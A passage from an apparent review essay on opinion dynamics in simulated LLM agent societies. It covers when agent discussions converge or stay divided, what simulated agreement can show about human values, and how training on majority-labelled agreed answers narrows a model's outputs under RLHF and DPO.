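Chuang and colleagues describe this as fragmentation, but under the strong instruction the spread was at most about the same as at the start. The agents largely kept the range of stances the program had assigned them, like agents in a bounded-confidence model whose bound is close to zero. In a variant where agents remembered summaries instead of every message, the spread for true wordings rose to 1.65. That fits Dandekar's model of biased reading better, because agents in that model can become more extreme.

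Newer models behave similarly. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* placed agents in two communities with opposite starting opinions and tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. With a confirmation-bias prompt, it did not shrink, ending at 102–109%. None of the models spontaneously showed the repulsion that Jager and Amblard assumed, in which an agent moves away from a hostile neighbour.

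### Contact between the camps

Under averaging, separating two camps mostly buys time. Suppose the camps are equally large and every agent gives a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight to the other camp. If the camp means are $a$ and $b$, then after one round

$$a' - b' = (1-2\varepsilon)(a-b)$$

If a quarter of the weight crosses between the camps, the gap halves every round. If only 1% crosses, half the gap remains after 34 rounds, but it keeps shrinking. The division is permanent only if no weight crosses ($\varepsilon = 0$).

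*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) varied the contact between 100 agents that debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship. A homophily setting, $h$, controlled how strongly agents preferred links within their own camp. At 0 they linked only to the other camp, at 0.5 they had no preference, and at 1 they linked only to their own. In the first set of runs, half the agents started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree".

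Most Llama 3.2 3B agents moved to moderate agreement within 20 rounds when homophily ($h$) was 0.25 or below. More homophily slowed this shift, and at $h = 1$ agents still held several stances after 100 rounds. Averaging would also be slower with more homophily, but it would have moved the group to neutral. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed split about evenly at every setting, even when they linked only to opponents, so the network can't explain their division.

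The update rules made division more likely. An agent that accepted an argument moved one step towards its opponent, and one that rejected it moved one step away, as in Jager and Amblard's model. All the agents started at the ends of the scale, so an agent that rejected every argument stayed where it was and could not be distinguished from one that ignored them all. The rules also left both stances unchanged when two partners already agreed. At $h = 1$, if there had been no links between the two camps, neither could have moved, whatever the model wrote. Some links probably did connect them, since the Llama agents drifted even at $h = 1$.

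The network mattered more when the camps were unequal in size. When 90 agents started against the statement and ten in favour, Llama populations still moved to agreement at $h = 0$, but stayed mostly opposed at higher settings. Cau and colleagues then told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Gemma agents began to change their minds for the first time, and at $h = 0$ the minority of ten grew substantially, probably because agents in the majority had almost no neighbours from their own camp, so a position with 10% support looked nearly unanimous to them. Llama agents moved towards agreement even at $h = 0.75$, where this explanation does not apply, so a general readiness to agree must also have contributed.

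This study used two small models, one topic and a single network for each setting. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) used eight models and up to 10,000 agents, and found that algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well connected a network is, did not explain the outcome. The claim that a network can delay agreement seems safer than the claim that it determines whether a group agrees.

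Agents may also separate themselves. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let each agent choose which peers to take seriously, judging only by their texts, and then showed it only those peers' writing. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers with similar stances, and the standard deviation of their final stances was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone read everyone. This resembles bounded confidence, except that the agents did the selecting, so it is one of the better examples of agents maintaining a division themselves. But Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which also preferred similar peers, ended with slightly less spread than in the open discussion (0.31 against 0.36), and GPT-5.6 Sol agents had almost no such preference.

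In another condition, the researchers gave agents group labels based on their starting stances, told them each group's position and gave their own group more weight. The standard deviation rose from 0.47 to 0.58 among GPT-4.1 agents but stayed level or fell for the other five models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 "polarizes outright", but its agents had reached 0.60 in the control without any discussion, so the labels may only have stopped discussion from reducing the spread. No population in the study polarized from a neutral start.

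### Personalities and values

A persona can affect the outcome even if it doesn't mention the topic. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* varied agents' "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). In each of 991 runs, the agents, usually 100 of them, posted on a simulated social network and privately reported their stances on a scale from −3 to +3. Most runs used Llama-3.1-8B.

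The final variance in opinions on gun control averaged 1.34 when all traits were medium, 0.30 when agreeableness was high and 2.71 when neuroticism was high. In the runs chosen as typical, the agreeable society ended up split 98 to 2 and the neurotic one 51 to 49. The agreeable agents also became more extreme on average, so they did not compromise. Reinforcement models such as Baumann's can produce either outcome, depending on how much agents hear from the other side. Across six topics, opinions in neurotic societies moved apart on five but converged on immigration.

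The neurotic agents' answers on a neutral topic varied unusually little, so they were not simply giving extreme answers to everything. The social network's feed favoured posts by agents with similar opinions, but 33 of 36 effects kept the same direction when that preference was removed. However, none of the 991 runs tested how agents answered without reading each other's posts. The neurotic agents might have taken the same positions alone, in which case the division came directly from the persona.

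Opinions also ended up more varied in societies whose agents had widely varying personalities. The final variance, averaged over gun control and immigration, was about 1.58 in these societies, compared with 0.49 in societies of similar agents. The varied societies were also less segregated. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed no such effect, although its agents responded strongly to personality in other ways.

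Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied values instead in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, using communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents run on Llama-3.1-70B. A model first wrote stories about ethical dilemmas that reflected particular values. Each agent then worked out its own values from such stories, rather than simply being given a label such as "security" or "benevolence". The agents talked for 25 rounds with partners they chose, and then each proposed two rules for a community constitution.

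In Huang and colleagues' simulations, agents with a single value mostly talked to others with similar values and formed closed clusters. Agents with two related values also formed clusters, but with more links between the clusters. In Mäs and Flache's model, the same preference for similar partners can split a group permanently. Huang and colleagues show who talked to whom, but not how far apart the clusters' positions were, so their networks are not yet evidence of lasting division.

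The constitutions were less varied than the values. In communities without assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", stressing cooperation and the common good. With assigned values, 80.3% were still Rousseauian, while 15.7% were "Lockean", stressing individual rights and fair procedure. If the remaining 4% counts as one type, $2^H$ is about 1.8, so a population designed to cover a wide range of values produced the equivalent of fewer than two equally common kinds of rule. The extra variety probably came from the assigned values, and the agents didn't have to reconcile their differences, since they wrote their proposals independently and never had to vote.

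### Attachment to a first answer

He and colleagues kept each agent's first message in the prompt for 20 rounds to imitate the attachment to initial opinions in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. Five agents discussed what kind of person "Noah" is, an invented topic chosen so that the language models would have little prior opinion about it. The opinion trajectories mostly fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's model, except those of Mistral Large.

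The agents' attachment to their initial opinions was weak, though. Average susceptibility to the others ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. With equal weights, that leaves about 3% of the initial variance in opinions for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Mistral Large, so an observer would call both results agreement.

A good fit also doesn't show that attachment was needed to explain the data. He and colleagues fitted DeGroot's rule to runs without the first message and Friedkin and Johnsen's to runs with it, and DeGroot's had the smaller error for all five language models. A fair comparison would fit both rules to the same runs. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did this with several rules, and Friedkin and Johnsen's fitted best both for GPT-4.1, which kept much of its spread, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost most of it. To predict whether a group will stay divided, a developer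 therefore needs to know how strong the attachment is as well as which rule fits best.

Some groups resisted consensus much more strongly in the "town halls" of *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, where six agents exchanged free text. On a scale from 0 to 100, groups of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agents ended with average spreads below 5, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents ended with spreads between 59 and 76. This ordering also held on sparser networks. The experimenter assigned the starting stances, but whether agents gave them up depended on the model.

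Averaging does not easily explain one of these cases. A single neighbour's text moved a DeepSeek agent 27% of the way towards that neighbour, while the texts of a whole group moved it about 1%. Under any rule that adds up or averages influences, a group that agrees should move an agent at least as far as one of its members does. Across 15 models, those that responded more strongly to one neighbour tended to respond less strongly to a group, but this pattern could be due to chance.

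### Answering at once or in turn

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) let different models start from their own judgments, whereas the designers of all the experiments above chose the agents' initial stances, values or personalities. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Wan and colleagues also used. The dilemmas were selected because human commenters disagreed about them. The models had to choose one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. Their prompt instructed them to find the correct verdict and not to change it just to reach consensus.

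The table shows debates between two models that answered simultaneously, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini resolved 290 disputes after the first round. GPT changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 debates, so at least 284 of those disputes ended with GPT's initial verdict. DeGroot's rule produces the same result when one agent gives weight only to its own opinion.

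When the models took turns, GPT became much easier to influence. If Claude answered first, nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT ended in the first round. If GPT answered first, only about 40% did, fewer than the 66% in which they agreed without seeing each other's answers. In a statistical model fitted to all the debates, each verdict already given in a round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. GPT was thus easily influenced before it committed to a verdict but rarely influenced afterwards, whereas the averaging models give an agent the same weights in every round. When all three models took turns, virtually every debate ended in consensus.

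The first-round disagreements were real differences between the models, but speaking order strongly affected how many remained. Models told to focus on convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less and reached consensus less often. Models told to give consensus the same priority as correctness changed their verdicts more but did not agree more often.

Some evidence suggests that the models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, choosing up to five from a list of 48. The overlap between the two sides' values rose by 30–60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, and by 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus. Persuasion would produce this pattern, but so would a model that first adopts the other model's verdict and then cites values that justify it.

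Lasting disagreement may also reflect an unstable model. Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach consensus in 28–31% of its debates, about twice as often as the 70B version, even though it changed its verdict more than any other model.

### When debate reduces agreement

Discussion can reduce agreement within a group. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three Qwen 2.5 72B agents answer 500 medical exam questions, read one another's answers and answer again. The share of questions with no majority answer rose from 0.4% before this debate to 15.2% after it, and from 5.6% to 14.2% on a second set of questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, only 2% of questions in the second set lacked a majority after debate.

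Wang and Yang think that the pressure to revise removed reasoning steps without replacing them with shared ones, and that agents adopted one another's answers without the reasoning behind them. Copying can't account for the missing majorities, because three agents who hold at most two different answers can't end up with three by copying each other. At least one agent must have given a new answer or failed to give a readable one. About 5% of the agents on the majority side in one test wrote no identifiable reasoning steps after the debate, which suggests that some output was failing.

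The discussion format was clearly part of the cause. When Wang and Yang required every claim to name a supporting medical fact, and every reply to agree with, dispute or extend a specific claim, the share of exam questions without a majority was again 0.4%. Repulsion models are the closest mathematical parallel, but in those models agents move away from views they reject, and nothing in the experiment shows that this happened. The agents may have been confused by these 76 questions, so a developer could be wrong to count them as preserved diversity.

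### Disagreement as a design choice

Designers could avoid choosing the amount of disagreement themselves by copying the characteristics of real people. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* tried this for personality, using averages and spreads from 320,128 people who had filled in a questionnaire. They were volunteers, so they do not represent a whole population. The simulated society had a variance of about 0.48, compared with 1.26 when every trait was set to a medium level, and its agents replied to agents on the other side less than in any other condition in that set of experiments. The more realistic personalities produced a less realistic outcome, since real people with such personalities do not largely agree about gun control and immigration.

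A designer can make simulated agents divide by telling them to dismiss opposing evidence, or agree by letting them answer in turn. Neither result shows how people would respond to the same arguments. To learn that, the designer would have to fix the prompts, network and speaking order in advance and compare the result with a human group discussing the same question.

The method also affects how useful a divided transcript is as alignment data. An accountant agent with the strong confirmation-bias prompt will probably still favour growth in the last round. But if it dismissed the nurse's account of patients in a heat wave because it was following the prompt, the transcript gives a model two positions to train on but no example of how someone who holds one might answer the other.

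## What agreement among agents shows about human values

If 25 language agents discuss environmental policy and all end up saying the environment should come before growth, a developer could draw three conclusions of very different strength. The first is that these agents agree, which the transcript shows. The second is that people would agree if they discussed the same question, which a survey or an experiment could refute. The third is that people ought to agree, because the environment should come first. No survey can settle that, since large majorities have sometimes approved of practices that few people now defend, such as denying women the vote.

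Agreement among simulated agents must at least correctly predict what people would agree on if it is to be used as alignment data. Otherwise, a model trained on that data learns only what another model tends to output.

### The case for simulated consensus

The best reason to trust an answer that agents agree on is that it has survived criticism from many directions, so it should be better than any single agent's first draft. An agent that answers alone may never consider who pays for the transition. In a discussion, the accountant asks, and the others have to reply or change their plan. People test their opinions in much the same way, and Liu and colleagues based Stable Alignment on the idea that people also learn norms from other people's reactions.

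Agreement is also the right target for some questions. Nearly everyone thinks stealing from a cash register is wrong, and a model would be worse if it presented theft as one reasonable option among several.

However, a developer can't recognise a shared norm from simulated answers alone. Real Singaporean respondents were divided about immigrants filling job vacancies, but Lam and colleagues' simulated ones agreed about this nearly as much as they did about theft. Similarly, Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose moral dilemmas that divided human commenters, yet their models came to agree on most of them. When three models took turns, the order of speaking also affected which verdict they agreed on. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict that the writer was not at fault, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

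It is also doubtful that the agreed answers survived criticism, because many critical facts dropped out of the discussions that Wan and colleagues analysed.

### Why 25 agents may count as two

A mathematical argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose that a question has a correct answer and that 25 voters each find it with a probability of 60%, independently of one another. The majority is correct if at least 13 of them are:

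$$P = \sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85$$

So the group is right about 85% of the time, and a larger group would be right more often. This result is called the Condorcet jury theorem. The effect reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

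Independence here means that one voter's mistake tells you nothing about whether another voter is mistaken. Agents that run on one model share a prior, so they fail this condition even before they read one another. Let $p$ be each agent's chance of being right, $n$ the number of agents and $\rho$ the correlation between any two votes. The share of correct votes then has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

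For independent votes, the bracket is 1. Dividing $n$ by the bracket therefore gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{25}{1+24\times 0.5} \approx 1.9$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, 25 agents are equivalent to about two independent voters by this measure. A thousand agents are also equivalent to about two, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

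The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose the agents all give the same answer on half of the questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. On the other half, they vote independently. The correlation is 0.5, and the majority is right about 72% of the time. Now suppose that on every question each agent follows a shared answer with 71% probability and otherwise votes independently. The correlation is still 0.5, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent, because the followers decide nearly every vote.

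This does not prove that discussion is harmful, because discussion might make each agent more accurate as well as more like the others. If it raised individual accuracy from 60% to 75% and left everyone in agreement, the group would be right 75% of the time. That is worse than 25 independent voters but better than either of the correlated groups. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out which effect is larger.

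### Agreement on wrong answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran this test with teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents answered a question, revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning, and then voted. In a control, they revised just as often but saw only their own earlier answers. One set of questions was arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and the other was multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. In the table, agreement is the share of agents who gave the team's most common answer.

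| Model and questions | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Correct, alone | Correct, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
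| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Debate raised agreement in four of the six rows and lowered accuracy in all six, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen's multiple-choice teams are a better example of false consensus than Ministral's arithmetic teams, whose result is the most dramatic but whose agents hardly agreed. In Qwen's teams, nine in ten agents backed the same answer, and that answer was wrong on nearly two questions in five. In Ministral's teams, at least one of the ten agents had the correct answer in 53.0% of cases, but the vote picked it in only 20.7%. Agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses.

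Bertalanič and Fortuna report that Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers after reading other agents' responses and abandoned 12.9% of their correct ones, which they call a net-constructive pattern. But the two percentages have different bases. If about 60% of answers start out correct, the agents lose 7.7 correct answers per hundred and gain 7.6, so reading one another's responses has almost no net effect on accuracy.

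These models were small and had no roles or instructions on how to debate, and stronger models may gain more from discussion. Samanta and colleagues also found that the majority answer after a debate was a useful training label in mathematics. Agreement can therefore be evidence of correctness, but both teams needed an answer key to measure how strong that evidence was. On a question of value, a developer would have only the two agreement columns and no answer key.

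### What could serve as the correct answer

To apply the jury theorem to values, a developer has to define what counts as a correct answer. One option is whatever a particular population believes now. The agents would then be forecasting public opinion, and the developer could check their forecasts against a survey. But if 60% of the population puts the environment first, the correct forecast is a 60–40 split. A majority vote can return only one side, so it would hide that split even if all 25 agents were perfectly informed.

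Another candidate is what people would believe after hearing the arguments. This fits the purpose of a simulated discussion much better, and experiments with people can estimate it. Some philosophers would propose a third, a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If there is such a truth, the theorem applies in principle, but nobody can check whether the agents are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, adding agents makes the result worse.

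### How people deliberate

Deliberative Polls come closest to measuring what people would think after hearing the arguments. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss balanced briefing materials and question experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such event, "America in One Room", held in Dallas in 2019. There, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of discussion in moderated groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires. Another 844 voters filled in essentially the same questionnaires without taking part in the event. The organisers allowed no votes or shows of hands and did not ask for a consensus.

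Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals and, by Fishkin and colleagues' count, moved closer on 22. Three days of well-organised discussion reduced the average gap between the party means on all 26 by less than a quarter, from 3.9 points to 3.0, while the control group hardly changed. On the other 21 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Participants also came to feel 13 to 14 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, so people can learn to get on better without giving up most of their disagreement.

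On two proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction instead of meeting in the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic opposition also grew. Support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. People who hear new arguments can end up well away from the average of their starting views, so a similar shift among agents does not prove that a simulation has failed. The shift is a problem if people would not have made it, as may happen when agents move to their model's own leaning.

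People also conform, especially in like-minded groups. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in such groups. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. The same researchers report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that diversity of opinion within the groups also fell, even in anonymous statements. Since people also tend to converge on one side, it would be unfair to hold agents to a standard of open-mindedness that people don't meet.

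### A machine that looks for common ground

The best-known experiments on AI-assisted agreement used human participants, with a language model only as mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the "Habermas Machine" and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Typically, five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The machine used these predictions in a simulated election to pick the best statements. Participants then ranked those statements themselves, criticised the winner and received revised versions.

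Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the difference between the percentage of a group on each side, which is 20 points for a 3–2 split and 60 for a 4–1 split. The difference rose by about eight points on average, as if one in every five groups had moved from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split. In one set of experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, though unanimity is much easier to reach among five people than among 25.

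In a control, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Of the human experiments, this one most resembles a simulated society, where agents also read one another's texts without a mediator. The groups of agents that Fadel and colleagues studied lost most of their variance this way. The contrast is large, though people might have moved further if they had been required to rewrite their opinions for ten rounds.

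The statements came to overrepresent minority views, even though participants moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Among discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority grew in 20–26%. Because a text and its readers' stances can shift in opposite directions, a developer should measure them separately.

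The weights are averages calculated from a numerical representation of each text's position, so they don't show whether a statement contains the minority's reasons. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a system of this kind should guarantee minorities some influence "for every possible group deliberation". Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that a designer could give minorities more weight by changing the rule for counting votes. That flexibility is useful, but it also makes the balance in the final statement depend partly on the designer's idea of fairness.

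### Good discussion among similar agents

Questions about values have no answer key, so a developer may judge an agreed answer by the quality of the discussion that produced it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) shows why a good discussion is not enough to make the answer trustworthy. In 1,320 simulated discussions on topics from real citizens' assemblies, groups of five agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, close to the 2.98 scored by people in a European deliberative poll.

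The agents also filled in the surveys that the assemblies had used, rating statements about the topic and ranking policy options. Before the discussion, the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people. Four agents who all favour the environment from the start can give reasons, thank one another and build on each other's points. They would score well for conduct even though the group included no supporter of growth.

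Flechtner's figure probably overstates how alike agents have to be. All agents in a group received the same instructions and ran at temperature zero, so there was little to make copies of one model differ. Groups that combined models from different developers give a better estimate, and their starting distance was about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

Political scientists have a measure that looks beyond conduct, the Deliberative Reason Index. It is based on the idea that people can disagree about what to do and still share an understanding of why they disagree. If $C_i$ stands for participant $i$'s ratings of the statements, $P_i$ for the ranking of the options, $\rho_s$ for the rank correlation between two participants and $n_p$ for the number of pairs, then

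$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\big|\rho_s(C_i,C_j)-\rho_s(P_i,P_j)\big|$$

Suppose the accountant and the nurse have a correlation of −0.6 on the statements and −0.5 on the options. They disagree about both to a similar degree, so the pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the correlations were +0.5 and −0.2 instead, the pair would score −0.4, because their shared views about the issue would not explain their different choices.

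Discussion raised this index by about 0.03 among agents whose prompt explained the norms of good deliberation, compared with 0.10 among people. The agents' gain was uncertain, and their index fell on contested topics such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The largest gain, 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge. But a group of identical agents would get a perfect score, because any two of them have a correlation of 1 on both parts of the index. Flechtner therefore treats diversity as a separate requirement, and a developer has to measure it before the discussion starts.

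The distances can also be used to compare how much people and agents converge. In the human assemblies, the average distance fell by about 6%, from 18.8 to 17.6. The variance losses of 70–86% that Fadel and colleagues measured among agents correspond to a fall in distance of roughly 45–63%. The comparison is rough because the assemblies' surveys covered dozens of items and Fadel and colleagues assigned strong opposing stances at the start. Flechtner's agents moved slightly apart, but they started so close together that they had little room to converge.

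In a small pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on five clusters of real survey answers. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because each group had one agent from every cluster, whereas randomly chosen people often resemble each other. After the discussion, the agents agreed more about the statements but no more about the options, while people had come to agree more about both. Flechtner concludes that agents adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, but the agents could also have reconsidered their reasons without changing their preferences. In either case, starting with varied personas was not enough to make the agents deliberate as people did.

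### Whether people ought to agree

Even an accurate forecast of what people would accept doesn't establish that they should accept it. The Habermas Machine searches for statements that people will endorse, and Flechtner objects that high rankings can't show whether participants worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everybody could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas did not make consensus its goal. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a "settled disagreement", even if it doesn't match their own view. A developer who stored such a statement as agreement on the policy would misread what the participants had endorsed.

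A claim about what people ought to think needs reasons, and a simulated discussion can supply some. If the nurse agent gives a good answer to the question of who pays for the transition, a person can judge it on its merits. Its acceptance by 24 copies of the same model would count as further evidence only if the copies were reliable judges of such answers and at least partly independent of one another.

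Many questions combine a shared norm with a contested one. Nearly everyone may agree that workers who lose their jobs to a new environmental law deserve help, but disagree about how many jobs the law is worth. Agreeing easily on the first point may lead agents to agree on the second, and an agreed text that covers both makes the two points look equally settled. To avoid this, a developer would have to split the text into separate claims and look for evidence of human agreement on each one.

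## What training on agreed answers does to a model

Even a group that stays divided can produce one-sided training data. Suppose 25 agents finish a discussion with 15 putting the environment first and 10 putting growth first. Under the majority labelling that Samanta and colleagues use, each of the 15 majority responses can be paired, as the preferred answer, with each of the 10 minority responses. All 150 possible pairs favour the environment, even though 40% of the agents put growth first.

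If each agent instead cast one vote between two fixed texts, 15 pairs would favour the environment and 10 would favour growth. Majority rule causes the loss, so it would also occur if a developer polled 25 people and kept only their majority answer. Individual votes preserve the split only if the developer collects them before discussion has brought all 25 agents to one side, because after that the votes are 100/0 as well.

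### From labels to a reward gap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, starts by fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

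If 60% of the pairs favour the environment, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If all the pairs do, no finite gap fits best, because a wider gap always brings the predicted probability closer to 100%. The gap then depends on how long the developer trains, and it doesn't show how many agents disagreed.

DPO has no separate reward model but behaves the same way. With 60/40 labels, its loss is lowest when the odds of the environmental answer are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value. With unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as those odds rise.

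### What the penalty for drift preserves

In the second stage of RLHF, the model learns to write answers that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, called the reference. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so $r(y) - \beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ must be equal for all answers. Solving for $\pi$ gives

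$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With two answers, training therefore multiplies the reference odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model picks the environment over growth 60/40 and the reward gap is 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is about 7.4, and the split becomes 92/8. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000, and the model picks growth about once in 33,000 answers.

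*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under such a penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability after training, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But as the last example shows, that probability can be so small that the model rarely makes the case for growth.

Labels that keep the 60/40 proportions can do much better. Training on them returns exactly 60/40, but only with a gap of $\ln 1.5$, an even reference and $\beta = 1$. The table gives the split after training on 60/40 labels, starting from three different references.

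| Reference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 69/31 | 77/23 | 99/1 |
| 80/20 | 86/14 | 90/10 | 99.6/0.4 |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this bias to the penalty, which ties the result to the answers that were already more probable under the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the penalty is weak, the objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution, so a better optimiser would only reach the narrow result more reliably.

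The middle row matters most for simulated data. If a model that leans 60/40 supplies the agents, and the developer trains the same model on their votes, the leaning is counted twice, once through the reference and once through the labels. The model ends at 69/31 even though nobody outside it has expressed a preference.

Without any penalty, the best policy is to write the highest-scoring text every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In the negotiation training of Anantaprayoon and colleagues, which has no such penalty, the lowest score in each group of eight negotiations rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest levelled off near 5. The negotiations became more alike in quality, as intended, but the scores don't measure how many different solutions they contained.

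The reasons behind an agreed answer may narrow too. In one of the four methods Samanta and colleagues tried, a response earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. By the formula, responses that reach the same answer by different arguments should keep their relative proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a worse outcome when $\beta$ is small. A real model usually can't match the ideal distribution exactly, and training then favours whichever achievable distribution earns slightly more reward, even if it contains only a few different texts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes collapse among equally good outcomes to maximising expected reward rather than to poor exploration.

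### Measured narrowing

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with RLHF at $\beta = 0.05$. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared them by wording, by embeddings, and by how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another. RLHF made the summaries of a post much more alike in wording and embeddings, but made no meaningful difference to how often they contradicted one another.

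Contradiction is the study's closest measure of difference in position, so the study is better evidence for uniform style than for uniform opinion. Summaries of the same post are also unlikely to contradict each other. According to the formula, raising the penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but it reduced diversity further. The formula describes the best possible policy, which actual training may not reach, so developers can't rely on a stronger penalty to protect minority answers.

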